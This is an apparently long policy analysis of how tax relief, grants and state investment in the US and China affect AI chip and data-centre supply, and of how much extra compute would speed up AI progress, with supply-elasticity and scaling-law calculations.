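Without subsidies, TSMC might not have managed to build all of this capacity in Taiwan, which is short of land, electricity and engineers. A second location could let it expand further. The grants and credits also mean a company loses less if it overestimates demand, which could lead a cautious one to build a little more. Both effects are hard to measure from outside, and it is a guess that 10% to 25% of the subsidised investment would not otherwise have happened anywhere in the world.

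On those figures, subsidies could reduce the cumulative supply of chips for years. Suppose that subsidies lead TSMC to build ten plants in Arizona, and that without them it would have built only nine, all in Taiwan. American fabs take longer to build, so the ten plants open 18 months later than the nine would have, but they make 11% more chips a year. Their cumulative output catches up 15 years after the Taiwanese plants would have opened. If a quarter of the Arizona capacity is new, rather than a tenth, it catches up after six years.

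The loss would be smaller if TSMC planned for the delay and kept more production in Taiwan in the meantime. The calculation also leaves out the main reason for the policy. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, chips from Arizona could be worth far more than the output lost to a slow start.

The subsidies may add more investment at companies with less money than TSMC. A struggling chipmaker such as Intel may be unable to raise the money for a new fab without help, and the fab might add capacity that no rival would have built. But the US government no longer requires Intel to finish any particular plant, so part of Intel's award may replace money it would have found elsewhere.

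The studies of tax relief give only a rough check on the 35% credit, because none covered a price cut that large. With Chodorow-Reich's range, a 35% cut would raise American investment in chip plants by 32% to 108%, so between a quarter and a half of the subsidised investment would not have happened in the United States without the credit. The share that would not have happened anywhere is lower, since some of that investment would otherwise have gone to Taiwan and South Korea.

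### Would data centres leave without the relief?

Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation warn that denying full expensing to AI data centres could drive AI investment overseas. They don't estimate how much investment would leave, and they expect the policy to shrink the American economy by less than 0.05% in the long run.

The model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggests that little investment in American data centres would move abroad if they lost upfront depreciation. In the model, this tax relief is worth about as much to a data centre as opening six weeks earlier. To make up for losing it by moving abroad, a company would have to find land, power and permits there with almost no delay. Companies also build far more in the United States than in the United Arab Emirates, although the Emirates score slightly better as a location in the model.

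The warning is more convincing for the other half of Senator Wyden's proposal, a tax on data-centre revenue, which would apply whether or not the owner makes a profit. Lautz and colleagues calculate that a 4% tax on revenue can take 40% or more of the profit of a business with high expenses. In the Phillips-Robins model, a 3% tax would reduce a data centre's value by about 5% if the owner could not pass it on to customers. That is around $500 million on a $10 billion site, which is eight times the loss from ending full expensing and more than the Emirates' whole advantage.

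If the warning were right about full expensing, it would weaken the case that the relief speeds up AI, because data centres that left the United States would still run AI models elsewhere.

### China's state investors

No published study compares subsidised and unsubsidised AI investment in China the way Zwick and Mahon compared American firms. It is also harder to imagine what would have happened without subsidies in China, because the state owns some of the companies, influences the banks and tells many customers what to buy. But there are good reasons to expect higher additionality than in the United States, especially for fabs.

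Much of China's capacity to make advanced AI chips would probably not exist without state money. Chinese companies have to make these chips with older machines than TSMC's, so they get fewer good chips from each wafer and each chip costs more. Private investors may have to wait many years for a profit, and may never make one. The national chip fund can accept that because its purpose is to replace foreign suppliers.

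Export controls weaken the argument somewhat. They stop Chinese customers from buying the best foreign chips, which increases demand for Chinese ones, so some fabs might now attract private money without subsidies. A state fund that invests in those fabs is paying for something the market would have built, and local officials who want quick returns have an incentive to choose such projects.

The export controls also narrow the gap between local and global additionality in China. A plant in Arizona can replace one in Taiwan because both serve the same customers. But TSMC cannot sell its best AI chips to Chinese buyers, so a new Chinese fab takes little business from it. Most of the capacity that the fab adds in China is therefore also an addition to the world's total.

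Data centres are a more mixed case. Alibaba and other private companies would build many of them for their own customers without subsidies. The state telecoms companies are more likely to build where Beijing wants capacity, including in western provinces far from most users. Private companies might never have built those sites, but if the sites stand half empty, much of the extra investment produces no extra AI.

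The state's spending can also displace private spending. If China Mobile buys 50,000 Huawei chips that Alibaba would otherwise have bought, the state has paid for a new data centre without increasing the country's total number of chips.

### From shares to dollars

The ranges below are judgements, and the Chinese ones rest on very little data.

| Support | Extra in the country | Extra in the world |
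|---|---|---|
| Full expensing for American data centres | 2–5% | 1–4% |
| American grants and credits for chip plants | 25–75% | 5–25% |
| Chinese support for advanced fabs | 50–80% | 40–75% |
| China's draft data-centre plan | 30–60% | 25–55% |

If half of what the four biggest American spenders plan to invest in 2026 qualifies for full expensing, the relief covers about $365 billion. If 3% of that would not have been invested otherwise, the relief adds about $11 billion to investment worldwide. China's draft plan would average $59 billion a year, and at 40% it would add about $24 billion. China would get about twice as much extra investment from a programme less than a sixth as large, provided that Beijing adopts the plan and the money buys chips that would not otherwise exist.

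## Can money buy more chips and power, and how soon?

A subsidy lets companies spend more on chips, but suppliers can sell only what they can make. In late 2026, memory, advanced wafers and the machines that print chips are all scarce, so most new money over the next two years would probably go towards higher prices. Over five years it could buy much more compute, though less in China, where export controls stop companies from buying some machines and memory.

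### Why a subsidy can raise prices instead of output

Suppose a government pays 10% of the price of every AI chip. The effect on output depends on the supply elasticity and on the demand elasticity, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. For a small subsidy:

rise in output ≈ s × (D × S) ÷ (D + S)

Here s is the subsidy as a share of the price, D is the demand elasticity and S is the supply elasticity. The table shows the results when s is 10% and D is 1.

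| Supply elasticity | Rise in output | Rise in the price sellers receive | Fall in the price buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 8% | 2% | 8% |

In the first row, sellers receive 8% more per chip, so they make 2% more chips. Buyers pay 2% less, so they want 2% more. The two price changes add up to the 10% subsidy. A demand elasticity of 1 is a reasonable guess, since it lies within Chodorow-Reich's range of 0.65 to 1.7 for how strongly firms respond to cheaper capital.

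The supply elasticity is harder to estimate, but SK Hynix's results give a rough idea for memory. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% higher than a year earlier, according to Kwon and Park (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. If its output grew by 25%, for example, its average price must have more than tripled, which would put the elasticity somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. The estimate is rough because SK Hynix also switched to more expensive products and had planned some of the extra output before prices rose.

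Supply responds more over five years than over one because companies have more ways to expand. In the first year, chipmakers can mostly only get more out of the machines they have. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reported that ASML earned €3.29 billion in three months from servicing and upgrading installed equipment. Within two or three years, chipmakers can put machines in buildings already under construction. After five, they can have new fabs, and their equipment suppliers can have bigger factories.

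A subsidy can get one country more extra chips than it adds to world output, because that country's buyers can outbid buyers elsewhere. Suppose the United States buys 75% of the world's AI chips and subsidises its buyers by 10%, with a supply elasticity of 0.25 and a demand elasticity of 1 everywhere. American buyers would get 4% more chips, buyers elsewhere would get 6% fewer, and world output would rise by 1.5%.

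These results are the same whether the government pays the buyer or the seller of each chip. A grant for a new fab is different because it pays only for new capacity, so it doesn't raise the price of chips that companies were already going to sell, and it eventually makes chips cheaper. But the grant takes years to have this effect, and the new fab needs the same scarce machines as every other fab.

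A grant can also go to the wrong part of the supply chain. Suppose the world has enough memory for 10 million AI chips a year, enough packaging for 11 million and enough processor wafers for 12 million. Doubling the number of wafers would add no finished chips, because memory would still limit output to 10 million.

### Wafers, packaging and the machines that make them

TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometre lines in the second quarter of 2026 but could not meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). In June, chief executive C.C. Wei said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre lines and its advanced packaging were still short of capacity in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

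TSMC is already expanding quickly. Wei said on its October 2026 earnings call that it had nearly 20 factories under construction and would more than double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript. The company normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3-nanometre chips.

| New 3-nanometre fab | Planned start of volume production |
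|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan | 2028 |

A subsidy that starts now is too late to affect the decision to build these fabs. If construction takes as long as Wei has said, a fab begun in 2027 would reach full output between 2030 and 2032.

Packaging can expand sooner. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, by the same reporter as the September article, described market talk that TSMC would package at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. Suppliers needed at least seven to nine months to deliver packaging equipment.

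Lithography machines take longer. ASML (2026) can make about 65 standard extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2026. It plans to make 30% more in 2027, or about 85, and is considering another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110. By July, customers had booked nearly all of the capacity through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. In October, ASML said that even the planned increases would not fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

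If a subsidy helps a new fab get one of these machines before 2028, another chipmaker probably has to wait. ASML's customers include TSMC, all three big memory makers and Terafab, a plant Elon Musk is building in Texas to supply SpaceX and Tesla. Sending a machine to a new company instead of TSMC could even reduce the supply of AI chips for a while, because a beginner is likely to make fewer good chips.

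Orders for delivery after 2028 could do more to increase the supply of machines. Nordqvist reported that some customers were already interested in machines for 2029 and 2030, and that ASML was studying whether to expand beyond its plans. If subsidies allowed customers to place firm orders, that could persuade ASML to build a larger factory. ASML's risk is that customers' forecasts change before it delivers.

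### Memory companies have plenty of money

High-bandwidth memory is probably the tightest limit. SK Hynix expects to sell everything it can make through 2029, and customers want more than twice what it can supply (Dong, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Samsung has sold all of its high-bandwidth memory for 2027 and expects memory supply to stay tight in 2028 (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last through 2030.

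The supply of memory will grow more slowly than the number of fabs. Samsung's next generations of high-bandwidth memory use larger chips and need more wiring steps, so the same fab makes fewer chips. Some customers are adapting by moving from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight, which lets them build more AI processors from the same supply, although each processor may have less memory.

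Neither SK Hynix nor Samsung is short of cash. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026 and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won between July and September, more than the 76.8 trillion it plans to invest in the whole year. TSMC is in a similar position, with about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. A grant of a few billion dollars would change little for companies like these.

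The memory makers are more worried about building too much. Kwon and Park reported that SK Hynix is speeding up construction of the shells of its new fabs at Yongin and Cheongju, but will open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. A government could encourage it to install them sooner by promising to buy any unsold memory. But fourteen customers already provide much of that assurance through long-term contracts, usually for five years, with deposits to hold them to their orders.

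A purchase guarantee might therefore add some memory by 2028 or 2029. It would be most useful if the AI boom weakened and customers stopped signing contracts, because the companies might otherwise leave their new buildings half empty.

### Power, grid connections and local consent

Transmission lines in rich countries can take four to eight years to build, and waiting times for critical grid parts have doubled in three years, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). The United States imports many of the transformers it needs. If manufacturers have none to spare, subsidising buyers mainly raises the price of transformers, as it does with memory.

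In the next year or so, though, power may be less of a limit than chips for the largest American companies. TSMC sent its own teams to check construction and power at American data centres, and Wei said the results were good. SK Hynix expects large cloud companies' secured power to more than double in 2027 and their investment to grow by over 60%. Both companies sell to the data-centre industry, so they have some reason to be optimistic. Investors are less confident. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their peak, partly because of fears about delays in building data centres.

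China can supply power much faster than the United States. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times the American total, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of which should be renewable. Even if the new wind and solar farms produce only a fifth of their maximum output and the other new plants never run, the addition would supply about 200 gigawatts on average, roughly 40% of current American generation.

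This cheap electricity lets China use less efficient chips, but it can't make up for having too few of them. A 100-megawatt data centre that pays the Inner Mongolian price spends about $45 million a year on power. If Chinese chips needed twice as much power for the same work, the extra $45 million would be affordable for a site that costs billions.

American builders also need permission from people who live nearby. On 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

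A tax break for the owner doesn't address those complaints, and it may leave the town with less revenue to make up for them. Paying residents, or requiring data centres to pay for their own grid connections, would address the complaints more directly. So far the votes affect only a few dozen places, and companies can build elsewhere. But moving can be expensive, because a year's delay costs a data centre more than the usual state tax breaks are worth.

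Chinese companies face much less resistance to data centres, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026). If American opposition spreads, it could slow data-centre construction at about the time new fabs start to ease the chip shortage.

### What export controls do to Chinese supply

In most industries, a country can attract imports by offering higher prices. Export controls prevent China from doing this for the goods its AI industry needs most, including high-bandwidth memory and extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Chinese subsidies therefore have to pay for domestic substitutes, which take much longer to obtain than imports.

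Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. SMIC lacks extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes with older equipment. Each pass takes time and can introduce defects. If the extra passes halved the number of wafers a production line finishes and cut the share of chips that work from 80% to 40%, the line would make only a quarter as many working chips.

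Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes how many AI chips it makes, but demand clearly exceeds supply. In September 2026, Huawei said that the training version of its Ascend 960 chip would arrive three quarters ahead of schedule, but admitted that it could not make enough chips (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Finishing a design early does not increase SMIC's capacity to manufacture it.

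Market shares can also be a misleading measure of progress. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by analysts, but Chinese companies could reach 90% without making more chips if Nvidia's sales in China fell far enough.

Memory is the bigger problem. No Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume by late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping its own high-bandwidth memory but had not named the manufacturer, so outsiders can't tell how much it will be able to get.

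### Can China fill its data centres by 2028?

James (2026) warned in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that the draft plan for a $295 billion national network could run into the limits of Chinese chip production. By a rough calculation, the plan would pay for 6.4 million Chinese chips, more than 100 times as many as the Zhengzhou centre was running. This assumes that 80% of the 2 trillion yuan goes to computing equipment, as in American data centres, that 80% of this equipment is Chinese, and that each AI chip costs 200,000 yuan, including its memory and its share of the server and network.

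Spread over five years, this is about 1.3 million chips a year. If each SMIC wafer yields enough working processors for ten chips, SMIC needs about 11,000 wafers a month, which is under 3% of Chinese capacity on the OECD's broad count. Most of the production lines in that count can't make good AI chips, and phone makers also want the best lines, but 11,000 wafers a month does not look impossible.

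High-bandwidth memory looks much harder to supply. At six stacks per chip, the plan would need nearly 8 million stacks a year, but the industry that would make them had not reached volume production in late 2026.

China can probably connect the planned sites by 2028, since it has the power, the builders and the fibre, but it is unlikely to fill them with Chinese chips by then. Its prospects of filling the sites would be much better if Huawei's memory supplier expanded quickly, or if the US allowed more foreign chips into China. The Trump administration has already reversed some of its restrictions, according to a 2025 article in Asia Times. A change in American rules could give Chinese companies more compute within months, which Chinese subsidies for fabs cannot do.

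### Subsidised projects that slipped or failed

Intel's Ohio fabs have slipped from 2025 to 2030 or 2031, despite $7.86 billion in CHIPS grants to the company. Those grants also cover projects in other states, and the government originally tied them to milestones, so the delay did not mean the whole sum had been wasted.

The German government pledged nearly €10 billion towards a €30 billion fab that Intel planned at Magdeburg. That was about a third of the cost, almost as generous as the 35% American tax credit, but Intel still cancelled the project in July 2025, along with a €4.6 billion assembly plant near Wrocław in Poland. Martín Espejo argues that subsidies can attract announcements, but a successful fab also needs customers, suppliers, trained workers and steady political support.

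Despite Intel's record, some subsidised fabs are making progress. TSMC now expects its second Arizona fab to start production slightly earlier than planned, and Samsung has begun to install equipment at its fab in Taylor, Texas. TSMC has more orders than it can fill, so it has a strong reason to finish the fab. A government that wants AI chips soon would do better to support a company that already has customers for them, even though such a company needs the money less.

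China has had too few users for its data centres. Asia Times reported that as much as 80% of the new computing capacity from the country's building boom was idle by 2025. The article dates from the second half of 2025, names no source for the figure, and gives it only as an upper limit for new capacity, so it is weak evidence about how much compute China wastes today.

The explanation for the empty data centres is more convincing than the number. Local governments and companies had launched more than 500 projects by 2024, many in western regions with cheap land and power. They designed many of the sites for training large models, but demand then shifted towards inference, which often needs different equipment and sites closer to users in eastern cities.

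People have probably started using some of that capacity since then. In 2026 Huawei could not make enough chips and the government was still adding data centres, which would be surprising if most good AI chips in China stood unused. But customers in Shanghai can be short of new Ascend chips while older ones sit idle in western China. The national computing network is partly an attempt to connect those customers with the idle chips.

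### What could arrive within two years, and what would take five

Subsidies work fastest when they put existing resources to use, such as idle chips or half-equipped buildings, and slowest when they pay for new fabs, power lines and technology.

| Support | When it could add compute |
|---|---|
| Connecting idle Chinese data centres to users | Within two years, if their chips suit the work |
| Packaging equipment | Within two years, if there are enough wafers and memory |
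| Grid equipment for finished American data centres | Within two years, if chips are waiting for power |
| Purchase guarantees for memory | About two to three years, using buildings already under construction |
| Grants for new fabs | First chips after about three years, full output after up to five |
| New transmission lines | Four to eight years |
| New manufacturing processes | Five to seven years |
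| Chinese substitutes for extreme-ultraviolet machines | Probably more than five years |

Tax relief for data centres can increase orders immediately, but in the first two years most of the extra orders are for chips that suppliers would have sold anyway. If the elasticity of demand is 1 and the elasticity of supply is S, the share of extra orders that turns into extra compute is S ÷ (1 + S). We can use this share to adjust the previous section's estimates of extra investment, which were about $11 billion a year from American full expensing and $24 billion from China's draft plan.

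The supply elasticities below are guesses. They are lower for China because it can't import the best machines and memory.

| Programme | Extra investment a year | Extra compute in the first two years | Extra compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American full expensing | $11 billion | $2 billion a year (S = 0.25) | $7 billion a year (S = 1.5) |
| China's draft data-centre plan | $24 billion | $2 billion a year (S = 0.1) | $8 billion a year (S = 0.5) |

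China's early figure would be higher if the network brought many idle chips back into use. The later American figure assumes companies can get enough power and permission to build, which depends partly on the next few elections.

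## How much faster does AI progress with more compute?

If a subsidy does lead to more working chips, it probably brings better models forward by weeks or months, not years. Suppose frontier developers' compute grows fourfold a year. In a simple model, 25% more compute then brings each new level of ability forward by about two months, and doubling compute brings it forward by six months. But developers also improve their methods, and AI now does part of that work. Extra compute could therefore speed up progress more or less than in the simple model, depending on whether researchers are short of ideas or of chips to test them on.

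### How compute produces better models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. With more compute, a developer can train a bigger model on more text, which usually improves its predictions.

Developers can also use more compute to give a model more practice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems such as writing a program that has to pass a test, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This takes a lot of compute because the model may need many attempts at each problem, but the gains can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, although the two were about equally good at predicting text. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

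More compute also lets researchers test more of their ideas instead of guessing which ones will work, and lets developers run more AI agents that do research themselves by writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said in August 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, was the main reason for the industry's capital spending, as Bao reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Sekhon added that current systems were still far from redesigning themselves.

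### Why each improvement costs more

Researchers measure the result of pretraining by the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. For each token in a test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51.

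Scaling laws are formulas that predict the loss from the amount of compute. A common form is:

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A and α from smaller training runs. If α is 0.15, for example, each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the avoidable loss (the part above E). The table starts with one unit of compute and an avoidable loss of 1.

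| Doubling | Compute after it | Avoidable loss after it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Second | 4 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Fifth | 32 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Tenth | 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

The tenth doubling takes 512 times as much extra compute as the first and reduces the loss by less than half as much. It isn't necessarily less useful, because a small fall in loss can bring valuable new abilities. Still, developers have to multiply their compute every year to keep progress going, so the effect of a subsidy depends on the percentage it adds to their compute rather than the number of chips.

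### From extra compute to time saved

Suppose that frontier compute grows g-fold a year and that a model's ability depends only on compute. A subsidy then raises compute by a fraction x above what it would have been. A level of ability that would have arrived in year T now arrives d years earlier, when the larger supply of compute reaches the same amount:

(1 + x) × g^(T − d) = g^T

Dividing both sides by g^(T − d) gives 1 + x = g^d. Taking logarithms gives:

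time saved in years = d = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(g)

If compute grows fourfold a year, 25% more compute saves 0.223 ÷ 1.386 = 0.16 years, or about two months. The table shows other cases, including 2.6% more compute, which is roughly what a company could add if it spent its whole saving from full expensing on more servers.

| Yearly growth in compute | 2.6% more compute | 25% more compute | Twice the compute |
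|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 14 days | 3.9 months | 12 months |
| Threefold | 9 days | 2.4 months | 7.6 months |
| Fourfold | 7 days | 1.9 months | 6 months |
| Fivefold | 6 days | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of frontier language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020. At that rate, doubling compute saves about five months instead of six.

Compute may grow more slowly in the next few years. If the four biggest spenders raise their investment from about $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, and a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, their purchases of compute will grow only 1.9-fold. Developers could still increase their largest training runs faster than that for a while by giving them a bigger share of the total. But if growth in compute slows to twofold a year, the same percentage increase in compute will save twice as much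 time as it would at fourfold growth.

Two months can matter when AI is improving quickly. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length rose from about an hour for public models in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on newer tests, and that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models that arrive two months early can do tasks about 45% longer than those otherwise available at the time, and models that arrive a week early can do tasks about 5% longer.

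### A one-off gain or faster growth

If a subsidy keeps compute 25% higher than it would have been, models arrive about two months early in 2028 and still only about two months early in 2032. If the subsidy ends and compute returns to its old path, later models arrive close to when they would have without it. Some of the gain could last if the early models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, as *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes.

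A fixed annual subsidy also speeds up progress less each year, because private spending grows. Suppose a government adds $50 billion a year to private investment of $500 billion, and private investment then doubles every year. The subsidy adds 10% to private investment in the first year, 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third. If compute grows fourfold a year, the subsidy makes a given amount of compute available 25 days sooner in the first year, 13 days sooner in the second and about a week sooner in the third.

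A tax credit for a fixed share of spending avoids this problem because its cost rises with investment, but the time it saves stays constant. To speed up growth, a government has to raise the percentage of extra compute it adds every year. Raising annual growth from fourfold to 4.4-fold, for example, would take 10% more compute after one year, 21% more after two and 61% more after five. Models would then arrive about four months early in the fifth year, and the gain would increase by another 25 days each year while the government could sustain the faster growth.

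When developers change how they use their compute, a one-off gain can look like faster growth. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning has been catching up with pretraining in scale, and that once it has caught up, it can grow only as fast as the total supply of compute. The commenter estimates that the whole effect may be to bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

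### Better methods also shorten the wait

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by training small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

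If methods improve a-fold every year however much compute developers have, the formula becomes:

time saved in years = ln(1 + x) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(a))

| Yearly gain from better methods | 25% more compute | Twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 months | 6 months |
| 1.9-fold | 1.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 months | 3.3 months |
| 10-fold | 0.7 months | 2.3 months |

The table assumes that compute grows fourfold a year. Faster progress in methods makes the extra compute save less time, because developers would soon have reached the same level without it. The tenfold row matches rumours about gains inside AI companies that Davidson (2026) mentions in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

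But developers discover many of these methods through experiments, which need compute. If progress in methods comes entirely from experiments, a developer with 25% more compute can run every experiment and training run about two months early, and the first formula holds again. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so if compute grows fourfold a year, doubling it would save between two and six months.

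Patel and Han's small models may also be misleading about what research does at the frontier. Patel and Han think research on model designs mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible. Without that research, large runs can become unstable or run out of memory, so developers would have had more compute than they could use.

### Can research replace compute?

AI agents could soon give developers far more research labour than they have now. If that labour can replace compute, progress could speed up without many more chips. But if every idea needs an experiment that uses a lot of compute, thousands of agents would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

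*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily a developer can make up for less of one by using more of the other. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back research.

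Labour and compute came out as substitutes in the simpler of the two models, but as complements in the one that accounted for how large the best AI models had become. Experiments on a small AI model may not show what will work in a large one, so each useful experiment may take more compute as frontier models grow.

An example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose labour and compute are equally important at first, and then AI agents increase research labour tenfold.

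| Elasticity of substitution | Research output after labour rises tenfold | Further gain from 25% more compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 22% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 6% |

If labour and compute are complements, automating AI research speeds up progress less, but a subsidy for chips becomes much more valuable. If they are substitutes, automation speeds up progress a lot whether or not the government pays for more experiments, though extra chips would still be useful for running the AI systems that do the research.

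*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives another reason to think that compute is hard to replace. It estimates that some of the most important advances, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Frontier developers' efficiency has improved by a factor of tens of thousands, while small developers' gains have been closer to those from better hardware. Limits on compute could therefore also slow progress in methods, both because new methods save less compute at small scale and because researchers are less likely to discover them.

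Davidson thinks this dependence on scale matters less than it seems. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with three times as much compute as the year before and finds that its new methods are about three times as efficient as the old ones. At the previous year's scale, the new methods would still have been about 2.5 times as efficient, so most of the gain would have come without any growth in compute.

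The two positions are compatible, because Gundlach and co-authors compare models of very different sizes, while Davidson compares models a year apart. A subsidy increases compute by even less than a year of growth does. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If that multiplier grows smoothly between the two sizes, 25% more compute raises it by only about 2.5%.

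### Is progress speeding up faster than compute?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, all measured on the same test data from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. This means that the probability the models assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year until early 2026, and has risen by about 17% a year since.

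If compute grows at a steady rate, scaling laws predict that the loss will fall more slowly each year. For the loss to fall seven times as fast through compute alone, compute would have to grow more than 10,000-fold a year instead of fourfold. So OpenAI must have found better methods, or used much less compute for pretraining in earlier years than it could have.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its technical problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using compute it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and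 GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

If OpenAI was catching up, the average over the whole period is a better estimate of the underlying pace. From late 2022 to November 2026, the loss fell by roughly 0.19, or just under 0.05 a year, which is about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. For example, it does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Two broad capability indexes show no sudden acceleration in early 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sevenfold figure is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining changed, but not that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

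METR's study of Anthropic is more relevant to AI-run research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that its models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate by itself.

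Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because that evidence could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Still, the result surprised some people. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

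The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, when OpenAI and others started to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. nostalgebraist thinks this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's similar acceleration in late 2025 came from making the same change later. If so, the cause would be a new use of compute rather than AI researchers.

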